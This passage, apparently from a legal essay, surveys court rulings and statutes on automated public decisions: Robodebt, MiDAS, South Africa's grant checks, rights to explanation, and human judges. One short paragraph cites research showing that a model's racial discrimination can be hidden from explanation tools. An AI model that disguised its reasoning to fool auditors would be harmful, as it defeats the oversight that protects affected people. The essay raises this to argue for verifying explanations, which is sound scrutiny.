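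A legislature can avoid this problem by stating who counts as the decision-maker when software produces a decision. Australia's social security legislation allows the department to use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's. The tax office had no such provision for waiving interest.

### Legislative permission in Germany and France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to fine someone who parked illegally. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a condition that requires evaluation is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

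Even when the rules are fixed, the Act requires an authority that uses software to consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the automated process would miss. German tax returns have a free-text box for this. If a taxpayer writes in the box that something needs attention, an official handles the return. A similar box could have helped the pensioners in the electricity example who pay their landlord for power.

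Welfare agencies follow a separate provision in Germany's social code, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It omits section 35a's condition about discretion. Agencies therefore have more freedom, but they need a reliable way to notice unusual cases. If they leave that to the same software, it may fail to flag the cases it cannot handle correctly. Section 35a covers only full automation, so an authority that has an officer sign each refusal can use a statistical score for a discretionary decision without meeting the section's conditions.

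In France, a 2018 law allowed authorities to base more individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators objected that an authority using self-learning software, which changes its own rules, would abandon its power to make rules. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC. It relied on several safeguards, including a ban on using sensitive data and a right of appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm.

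The Council also held that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it was applied to her. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This still permits some uses of machine learning. An authority could train a model on past claims, test it, and leave it unchanged until officials approve a new version. It would then know which rules it was applying at any given time, although it might still be unable to explain a particular refusal if the model were complex. A model that adjusted its weights every night would fail because two applicants with identical files could get different answers on consecutive days, under rules nobody had approved.

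### Teachers' posts in Italy

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considered the issue after a school reform in 2015. The education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across Italy. Some teachers ended up in provinces far from home, or in posts they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and nobody could tell them why.

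In judgment no. 2270 of April 2019, Italy's Council of State welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so officials had to exercise any discretion when they designed it, and judges had to be able to review it. In judgment no. 8472 and two companion rulings that December, the court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion, but it set three conditions: people must be able to know how the algorithm works, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for the decision.

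Under the condition of non-exclusivity, a human must be able to check, validate or contradict the automated result. The court took this partly from Article 22 of the GDPR but treated it as a general principle, which makes it useful where Article 22 does not apply. Italy's 2023 public procurement code contains a version of it.

The teachers won mainly because nobody could explain how the algorithm had assigned the posts, which the court considered a sufficient defect in itself. The judgments therefore give little guidance on how much a human must do. An officer who had approved the list of postings without being able to explain it would have met the non-exclusivity requirement only formally.

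### Visa refusals in Canada

Canadian courts have mostly asked whether a refusal was reasonable and paid little attention to the software used. Immigration officers use a program called Chinook, which displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet and helps them write notes for refusals. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who wanted a work permit to start a lift and escalator business argued that software had produced the refusal. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although the immigration department maintains that Chinook does not use AI. In his view, the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, and he upheld it.

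Under this approach, a court can set aside an unreasonable refusal even if an officer signed it. Federal Court judges have set aside many visa refusals because the reasons were generic or ignored important evidence, and those applicants did not have to prove anything about Chinook. The approach works less well if software selected what the officer saw. If the software left out an employer's letter, the officer's reasons may still look sensible, and the applicant may never learn why she overlooked the letter.

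Under the Canadian approach, courts also rely largely on the government's account of its own process to determine whether a decision was delegated to software. If an officer's name is on the decision, a court will usually presume that she made it, and the applicant has little evidence to rebut this. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires an official to make the final decision in high-impact cases, but it has the same weakness if nobody examines what the official did.

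### Airline passengers and individual review

The clearest European requirement that a human consider each case comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022). An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which checks the data against police databases and criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation argued that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

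The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. The directive requires a member of the unit to review each match individually, by non-automated means, before passing it to the police or another authority. The Court emphasised this requirement because the system made so many mistakes. According to European Commission figures, at least five of every six people the automated process identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

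The Court also required each unit to give its staff clear, objective criteria for verifying a match and checking that it is not discriminatory, and to keep records so that others can examine the review. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities should give preference to the reviewer's result. The criteria the software uses to find matches may not come from a self-learning system that can change them without human intervention. The Court was concerned that staff could not properly review a match if nobody understood why the system had produced it.

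A human reviewer who sees only the 6,000 matches cannot find a dangerous passenger whom the software missed. That may be acceptable for a rule designed to protect travellers from wrongful suspicion, but it would be a serious limitation in a benefits system that used software to decide whom to help.

The judgment interprets a security directive and does not bind welfare agencies. But these agencies often compare records in the same way, and a false match can leave someone without her only income. Courts have dealt with such mistakes differently in three benefit systems.

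### Robodebt and the average fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If they could not prove their actual earnings, sometimes from payslips several years old, the government treated the difference as a debt.

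For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings during the 13 fortnights when she received benefits, but averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of them. If that income would have reduced each payment by A$400, the department would demand A$5,200 that she did not owe.

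In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaged income alone could not establish her debt. The Federal Court made orders by consent, so it did not have to resolve a dispute on the point. When it approved a class action settlement in 2021, the court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal.

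The department lost because its averaging calculation could not prove what the law required the department to prove. The challengers did not need to show that a human should have made the decisions. Officers did much of the averaging by hand in the scheme's first year, and those debts were no more lawful than the later ones. Australian legislation also allowed the department to use computer programs.

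Automation did increase the damage. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers what someone had earned. After automation, the department started up to 20,000 reviews a week. A person doing the work might have noticed that the results made no sense, and could not have repeated the mistake so often.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment insurance, in October 2013. Over the next two years the state accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which a person had not worked. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could find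 that she had committed fraud.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and silence is weak evidence of that. The state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the disputed amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state collected such debts from wages and tax refunds, in some cases before people knew they had been accused.

The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them. It also reversed nearly half of the findings in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, an error rate near 50% is too high to justify a fraud procedure.

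Claimants sued under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claims proceed against agency officials because the claimants alleged they had lost property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. Both rulings concerned whether the claims could proceed, so neither court decided after a trial how much human judgment a fraud finding needs.

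Michigan's legislature was more direct and barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. It required an employee to examine the facts and determine independently whether the violation was intentional. Requiring a human here is sensible, because comparing two sets of earnings figures cannot show what a particular person intended.

### South Africa's relief grant

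South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without an income. It pays R370 a month to people with less than R624 a month. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases and, since 2022, against their bank accounts every month.

The database checks went wrong early. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* recounts that 2.1 million of the first 3.3 million rejections occurred because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. SASSA later said that up to 85% of those rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, might have been mistaken. The bank check was the next obstacle. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients, but only 5.2 million people qualified under the April 2022 rules.

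In the Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala found much of the scheme unconstitutional. He held that:

- SASSA had to accept applications at its offices as well as online, because many poor people have no smartphone or internet access;
- the database checks were unfair, because both sides accepted that the data were unreliable and SASSA did not verify why a person's name appeared;
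- the bank check was unfair, because it counted every deposit as income regardless of its purpose; and
- applicants had to be able to submit new evidence on appeal.

Twala described the bank check as "fully automated", but his order contains no general right to a human decision. He criticised the regulations because they gave staff no guidance on resolving conflicts between bank and database records, which left them with "unfettered discretion" over a constitutional right. He rejected the challenge to two screening questions about applicants' money because SASSA could legitimately ask them.

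Twala's most important correction was to limit "income" to money received regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" covers other regular payments only if they benefit the applicant and she has a legal right to them. Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy a school uniform for a niece. The bank check would treat her as having too much money, and so would an officer applying the same rule to the same total. The R700 doesn't count under Twala's definitions. But SASSA can't tell from the deposit alone what the money was for, so it would have to ask her or find out some other way, which can make a lawful rule harder to automate than an unlawful one.

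The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, for the social development department and SASSA, argued that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", as GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports. He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal and correct their information.

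Workload is a real concern. If an officer spent ten minutes a month on each of 15 million people, SASSA would need about 15,600 full-time officers working 160 hours a month, but the High Court did not order this. Jason Brickhill, representing the organisations that brought the case, told the judges that the order on in-person applications gave new applicants another option and left the online system in place. The state's argument about the verification checks is stronger. If both checks are invalid, SASSA will have only a declaration and a questionnaire until it designs a replacement, and people who do not qualify will find it easier to claim.

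Appeals do little to correct errors if they repeat the same checks. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports Brickhill's claim that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. Brickhill also cited sources that put wrongful exclusions from database errors as high as 33%. These are one side's figures, and a high refusal rate could partly reflect weak appeals. If they are roughly right, though, the appeal process probably doesn't find most of the mistakes. Reviewing a million appeals a month at ten minutes each would take about 1,040 officers, far fewer than the state's argument implies.

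Much of the dispute concerns the cost of grants, not staff. The Treasury told the court that wider relief could cost up to R139 billion a year. In October, allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026) gave a lower Treasury estimate, in which the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion if the ruling stands. A government may decide it cannot afford to pay everyone who is poor, but it should then change the eligibility rules openly. Twala found that the government had instead used procedural barriers to reduce the number of recipients.

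The appeal judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online, but reserved judgment. Their ruling was still pending in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The appeal court may still overturn the High Court's findings.

### A missing human or an unlawful rule

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the decision would still have been unlawful if a conscientious officer had applied the same rule to the same data. If so, automation was not the legal defect, even if it made the harm worse.

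| Case | Main problem | With an officer applying the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* | Nobody reached a conclusion about the interest | A deliberate waiver would have been a decision |
| Passenger data | Automated matches are often wrong | Lawful if she properly reviews each match |
| Italian teachers | Nobody could explain the postings | Still unlawful unless she could explain them |
| Robodebt | Averages could not prove a debt | Still unlawful |
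| MiDAS | Inadequate notice and no real inquiry into intent | Still vulnerable without notice, a hearing and evidence of intent |
| South Africa (under appeal) | Wrong test for income and unreliable data | Still unlawful |

Only the cases in the top two rows depend mainly on whether a human did something. *Pintarich* also differs from the others because the authority relied on the absence of a human decision, and the citizen lost.

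The distinction affects the remedy. If a court finds that nobody considered a case, it can send the case back for an official to decide. Sending cases back would not have helped in Robodebt, because an official could have repeated the averaging and reached the same false result. The department needed to get payslips or employers' records, or else drop the debt. In South Africa, employing thousands of officers to read the same bank totals would cost a great deal and leave the woman with the R700 no better off.

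MiDAS belongs partly in both groups. The discrepancy rule was a bad test of fraud whether a person or software applied it. But a lawful test would include intent, so a person would have to weigh the claimant's explanation. Lawyers who focus on the absence of a human may miss the simpler argument that a rule is wrong, but correcting the rule does not always make full automation lawful.

### Whether ordinary judicial review can cope

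Sales is "cautiously optimistic" that courts can adapt judicial review to automation without new legislation for every problem. Most of the necessary tools already exist. An authority may have fettered its discretion if it leaves a discretionary decision entirely to software, or overlooked a relevant consideration if it follows a score and ignores a medical letter. He suggests that some systems should only flag cases for an official, and that courts should ask how accurate a system is in practice and how relevant its inputs are to the decision's purpose.

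Sales expects court procedure to change more than the principles. English judicial review normally relies on written evidence and seldom involves experts, but judges may need experts to explain a model and may have to allow cross-examination. If an authority cannot explain how its system works, he suggests, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and require a human official to make it again. The rule is attractive because the authority chose the system and is better placed than the applicant to find out what it does.

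On delegation, Sales proposes treating the software's output as the act of the authority that chose to use it. This would stop an authority from avoiding responsibility in the way the Australian tax office did. But it would not establish that the authority was entitled to use software, or that anyone exercised the discretion Parliament conferred. Sales recognises this limit, since he also thinks a human must perform some public functions, much as a government should not outsource some functions.

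Some evidence supports his optimism. In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), four working mothers challenged how the British universal credit system assessed monthly earnings. If an employer paid wages early because of a weekend or bank holiday, the system could count two salaries in one month and none in the next, which made the women's benefits fluctuate and cost them money. The government argued that an exception would be difficult to build into an automated system. The Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to solve the problem was irrational. The judges relied on existing doctrine, and the ruling also helped other people with the same pay pattern.

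Robodebt is a less encouraging example. From 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the rulings were not published, and the scheme continued for more than two years. An authority can lose a few individual cases and still keep collecting from everyone else. Review also takes time. The South African organisations began their case in 2023, and more than three years later there was still no final ruling on the rules they challenged.

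Few people can bring such cases themselves. A lawyer's fee would soon exceed the R4,440 that the South African grant pays in a year. In his 2025 lecture, Sales argued that judicial review could fill gaps between regulatory regimes and guide authorities before they build their systems. That depends on organisations that can pay for a case about the whole system, and on judges willing to rule on it. If one applicant to the benefits office wins because an officer overlooked her letter, the judgment does not help the other 199 people refused that week unless the court finds a fault in the rule or procedure the office used for all of them.

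## The right to an explanation and to contest the decision

Suppose the benefits office refuses an applicant because its software counted two deposits of €450 as wages. The deposits were from her brother, who was repaying a loan. She asks for a human to review the refusal and writes that she has no job. The reviewer sees €900 of apparent wages and confirms the result. The refusal letter didn't mention the deposits, so she didn't know to dispute them. If it had, she could have sent proof of the loan, and the reviewer could have reversed the refusal.

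### Explaining the system, the outcome or the code

A general explanation describes how a system treats everyone. The office might say publicly that its model uses income, savings, household size and earlier claims, and that income counts most. The applicant could object if the list included something improper, such as her neighbourhood, but she would not learn about the deposits.

An explanation of the outcome covers the claimant's own claim. It might state that the office counted €900 as wages in March and would otherwise have paid her. She can contest that finding immediately.

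Access to the code or data lets someone examine the system itself. A programmer might discover that the software treats every deposit above €400 as wages, which would affect many other claimants. But the code alone would not show the applicant how the software handled her bank statement. The code for a statistical model reveals even less, because much of what determines a score is in the weights the model learned from past cases.

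Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017) that organisations only had to describe how the system worked in general. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that they must also explain individual decisions.

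### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

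The data protection authority ordered the company to explain itself. The company claimed a trade secret but lost in court in October 2019. The company then told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided the company had done enough. CK sued again.

The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert recommended disclosing the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

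In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in concise and plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data the company used. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, since people cannot effectively state their view or contest a decision, as Article 22 allows, if they do not understand the reasons for it.

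The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company had sent CK a formula with 40 variables, she would have known exactly how it calculated her score, but not whether she was refused the contract because of her age or her address. But this complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

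The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. For example, the company might say that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such an explanation is easy to understand and reveals little about the formula. But many changes could have produced a better score, and the company chooses which to mention. If it mentions her address and leaves out her age, she may never suspect age discrimination.

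CK also needed to know whether the explanation was true. The Court held that the company had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal. That helps CK because the contradiction was obvious. A customer who receives a false but plausible explanation has no such sign that something is wrong. The judgment also does not give that customer other people's scores, which the expert wanted CK to have so that she could check her own.

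The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like the one in an Austrian statute, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Secrecy can still justify refusing part of a request, but the customer should receive some information.

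### The Dutch draft and Article 86

The Dutch data protection authority turned these principles into practical advice in draft guidelines of 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should always give a general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision. A loan company, for example, could put it on the application form. When someone asks for a specific explanation, organisations should provide one that covers their data, the weight of each factor in their case, and intermediate results such as scores.

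The authority recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The first layer gives the decision, the person's rights and the most relevant data, and the person can click through to the rest. The authority also warns organisations against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. An applicant who reads that her income "may have played a role" still doesn't know whether to dispute it.

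The right has a weak point, which is that people must ask for the explanation. The applicant with the €900 has no reason to suspect a mistake about deposits, so she may never request the specific explanation that would reveal it. An office could easily avoid this problem by printing the deciding facts in every refusal letter.

The right in Article 15 also generally applies only when software made the decision. If the benefits officer studies the file for an hour and signs the refusal herself, the applicant may lose the right to an explanation of the score. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by covering decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a human made them. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and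 meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 does not specify whether she must be told how different data would have changed the score. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an office could argue that nobody can use it until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027. Like the rest of the Act, it generally does not cover programs that follow fixed rules.

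### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. SAS, a private company, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret, even from the district. For some years student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

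Teachers and their union sued under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The district admitted that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code. Scores could be wrong, but the district would not promptly correct an individual one, because it would have to pay to reanalyze all its teachers, which might change their scores too.

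A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose a teacher's students improve by 8.1 points, the average is 10 and the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is 1. Her index is −1.9, which Houston called "below" average. If wrong data about other teachers' students raise the average to 10.2, her index becomes −2.1, or "well below". She could not find the error by checking her own students' results.

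The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for retesting. The district court considered a description of the rating system inadequate for the same reason.

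The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. A similar argument had succeeded in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about risk scores in sentencing. The Houston court rejected the district's argument because the district's policies made it hard to believe an officer would freely disregard the score.

The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It held that when a public agency makes such serious decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The ruling puts pressure on the agency, which can choose a supplier willing to disclose its method. The European approach is more useful to someone like CK, who wants an explanation of a decision by a private company.

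The ruling has limited force as a precedent because it only allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, since the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the two sides settled that October. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss anyone over a score that they could not independently test or challenge.

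### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch SyRI system linked government records to look for fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour law. It awarded points for certain indicators, and a total above a cut-off produced a possible match. Staff checked the matches and could then file a risk report. The authorities could keep the report for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned about it.

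The state refused to disclose the indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not assess the state's claim that SyRI used only a simple decision tree. The court also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. The staff check did not solve the problem, because how staff made the final selection was also secret.

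The court decided the case on the right to private life, which requires a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on people's lives. It did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. Transparency mattered partly because of the risk of discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and without seeing the model nobody could tell whether it linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and states that the legislation has no binding effect.

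The judges did not insist on full disclosure and said that other legal safeguards might compensate for the lack of insight into the model. A government could, for example, let an independent body inspect the indicators and test them for bias. That would protect the public in general, but someone named in a mistaken risk report would still need to learn of it before she could correct it.

### The BOSCO source code

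Spain has a real scheme similar to the electricity grant in the earlier example. In 2009 the government introduced a discount on electricity bills for an estimated 5 million households, according to FSFE (2026), an organisation that campaigns for free software. After a court ruling led to stricter rules, existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, and a program called BOSCO reassessed them. An electricity company enters the customer's details and sees a green or red flag, with no reasons, and must follow it.

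Civio (2025), a Spanish transparency organisation, first asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. The country's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts agreed that the code could be withheld. They accepted that copyright protected it and that hackers could use it to get into databases that record, for example, who has a disability or has suffered gender violence. They also reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool and that courts could still review each refusal.

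Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). It accepted that the state owned the copyright but held that this did not automatically justify secrecy. Judges had to weigh any specific harm against the public's interest in finding out how the program decides and whether it makes mistakes. The missing reasons counted in favour of access. The court took the security risk seriously, but observed that developers can generally foresee such risks and design the software to reduce them.

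Under Spain's transparency law, anyone can use this route without having suffered a refusal or giving a reason for the request. It suits a program like BOSCO, because a programmer can compare each line of code with the legal conditions for the discount. It would achieve less with a statistical model unless the state also released the weights. Even with BOSCO, a pensioner who sees a red flag needs to know which condition she failed, and she cannot work that out from the code without her data. Quintana (2026) treats giving reasons as a separate, substantive requirement for automated decisions by public authorities.

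### What an effective contest needs

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but sets out almost no procedure for doing so. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should adopt such a right and design it carefully. They compare existing systems for disputes between individuals and companies, some of which set detailed rules while others let the company devise its own process.

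American law on credit card bills is a good example of detailed rules for disputes. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or at most 90 days. It may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, which gives it a reason to finish quickly. A customer can use this process without a lawyer.

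To contest an automated decision, a person needs notice, reasons, a chance to supply facts, a reviewer with power to reverse the decision, and a deadline. Notice comes first because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about, as in SyRI. It should also include instructions for objecting. The reasons must be specific enough to expose a mistake. The Houston court applied this standard, citing the rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error.

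The person must then be able to add facts. The benefits applicant needs to submit proof of the loan, and a reviewer who may look only at the original file cannot help her. For this reason, the South African High Court ruling on the relief grant, now under appeal, required the agency to accept new evidence.

The power to reverse a decision is harder to secure when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. Dun & Bradstreet can correct CK's score, but only the phone operator can offer her a contract, so she needs someone at the operator who can set the score aside. A public authority that buys scores from a contractor should keep this power itself, or its staff will only be able to forward complaints.

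Deadlines matter because delay can make a right worthless. The GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, with up to two more for complex cases. But CK had been trying to enforce a final judgment for more than five years when the Court of Justice ruled. Even a few weeks can be too long when subsistence benefits are at stake, so a better rule would be to continue existing payments until the review ends, except in cases of clear fraud.

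### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can satisfy people even when it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had a few pages, 60% agreed without a reason, but 93% agreed when she added that she had to make copies. When she had more pages, adding this reason made no difference. Someone who has lost a benefit may also read an explanation more critically, but an office could still use phrases such as "based on your overall profile" to discourage complaints.

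Explanations of complex models can also be false. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer could hide a model's racial discrimination from two popular explanation tools, which would point to harmless factors instead.

Auditors can test explanations, so the risk that some are false is a reason to verify them rather than withhold them. If the office tells the applicant that she would have qualified without the €900, an auditor can remove the deposits from a copy of her file and run the program again. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation was wrong. An office could run this check on a sample of refusals each month, and a regulator could repeat it.

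### Gaming and cost

The concern about gaming is stronger for fraud detection than for eligibility decisions. If a system flags people whose bank balance suddenly grows, a fraudster who knows this can keep the money in cash. But the conditions for BOSCO's discount are in published law, and a household that deliberately meets them is entitled to the discount.

Even a fraud detection office can usually explain more after a decision than before it. It could keep its full list of indicators secret while telling a particular claimant that it suspects an undeclared account. Under the Dutch draft, an organisation that limits an explanation must identify a concrete interest for doing so, not just a general fear that people will game the system. It must also tell the person that it is withholding something and explain why.

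The cost of explaining and reviewing decisions depends largely on how the system is designed. Houston's district chose ratings that it could not correct one at a time, so every correction was expensive. In the benefits office, software could print the deciding facts in each letter. If 20 of the 200 people it refuses each week objected, and each review took 45 minutes, the reviews would take 15 hours of staff time a week. Clear reasons might also reduce complaints, because some people would see that the refusal was right.

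### People who never object

Few people use rights of this kind. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, only about two in five Europeans had heard of their right to have a say in automated decisions. American health insurance offers a comparison, although many of its refusals don't involve AI. KFF, a health policy organisation, reported in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that customers appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims. Insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that customers appealed and overturned the rest.

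If only 1% of people contested their refusals, the benefits office would correct few of its mistakes. It refuses 10,400 people a year, and if a tenth of those refusals are wrong, 1,040 people lose money they should have received. Only 104 people would object. Even if all of them had been wrongly refused and won, 936 mistakes would remain.

Better letters and simpler forms would probably raise the number of objections but would not reach everyone. The office should therefore use each successful challenge to find similar mistakes. Once a reviewer finds that the software counted a loan repayment as wages, staff can search for other refusals that depended on a single large deposit and write to those people. Unions and organisations such as Civio can also look for these errors if the law gives them access to enough of the system.

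## Decisions reserved to human judges

An applicant who is refused benefits can often appeal to a court or tribunal. The judge may now have software too, which can summarise the file, look for precedents and draft the ruling. A state could in principle let the software decide the appeal as well.

Legal systems that have addressed the use of automated systems in judging generally reserve the decision to a human judge. They differ on how much preparatory work the judge may hand over to such systems, and on what should happen to a ruling if she hands over too much.

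### What a fair trial requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing, within a reasonable time, before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers criminal charges and disputes about civil rights, which include most claims to social security benefits. It does not say the tribunal must be human, presumably because nobody in 1950 imagined any other kind. The argument for a human judge therefore depends on the purposes of the tribunal, the hearing and the reasons given for a decision.

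A tribunal must be independent so that it can rule against the government. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. Software may be competent, but it has no integrity to assess. It is also easier to control than judges are. A government that wants different results from 1,000 judges has to pressure many people, and some will resist. If one model decides all their cases, whoever maintains it can change the results with a single update.

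A hearing lets the parties influence the decision. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) cites the maxim that "he who decides must hear", because a party is truly heard only if the person who hears her also decides her case. A language model can take account of everything she writes, and her arguments may change its answer. If being heard also requires someone to understand her, the model may not be enough.

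The court also gives a practical argument for judges to write their own reasons. People who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. A judge who lets software write the justification loses that check, even if she reached the conclusion herself.

Existing practice is looser than these arguments suggest. Juries convict people without giving reasons, and in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted this as long as the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the proceedings. Law clerks draft opinions for judges, and courts decide many appeals without an oral hearing. A fair trial seems to depend less on who writes the reasons than on whether someone with authority adopts them and another court can correct them.

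Human judges are also less accountable than the argument for them might suggest. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant alleged that a Nevada state judge had left her whole decision to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court dismissed his lawsuit because judges are immune from such claims. The court did not decide whether she had used AI or whether she was allowed to. The litigant could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal would work equally well against a software judge, but a disciplinary complaint would not.

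Article 6 gives strong grounds for rejecting a software judge that the government controls or whose rulings nobody can appeal to a human. It is harder to show that the article forbids software from giving a first ruling if the judiciary controls the system, its reasons are public, and either side can have a person decide the case from scratch.

### The risk score in *Loomis*

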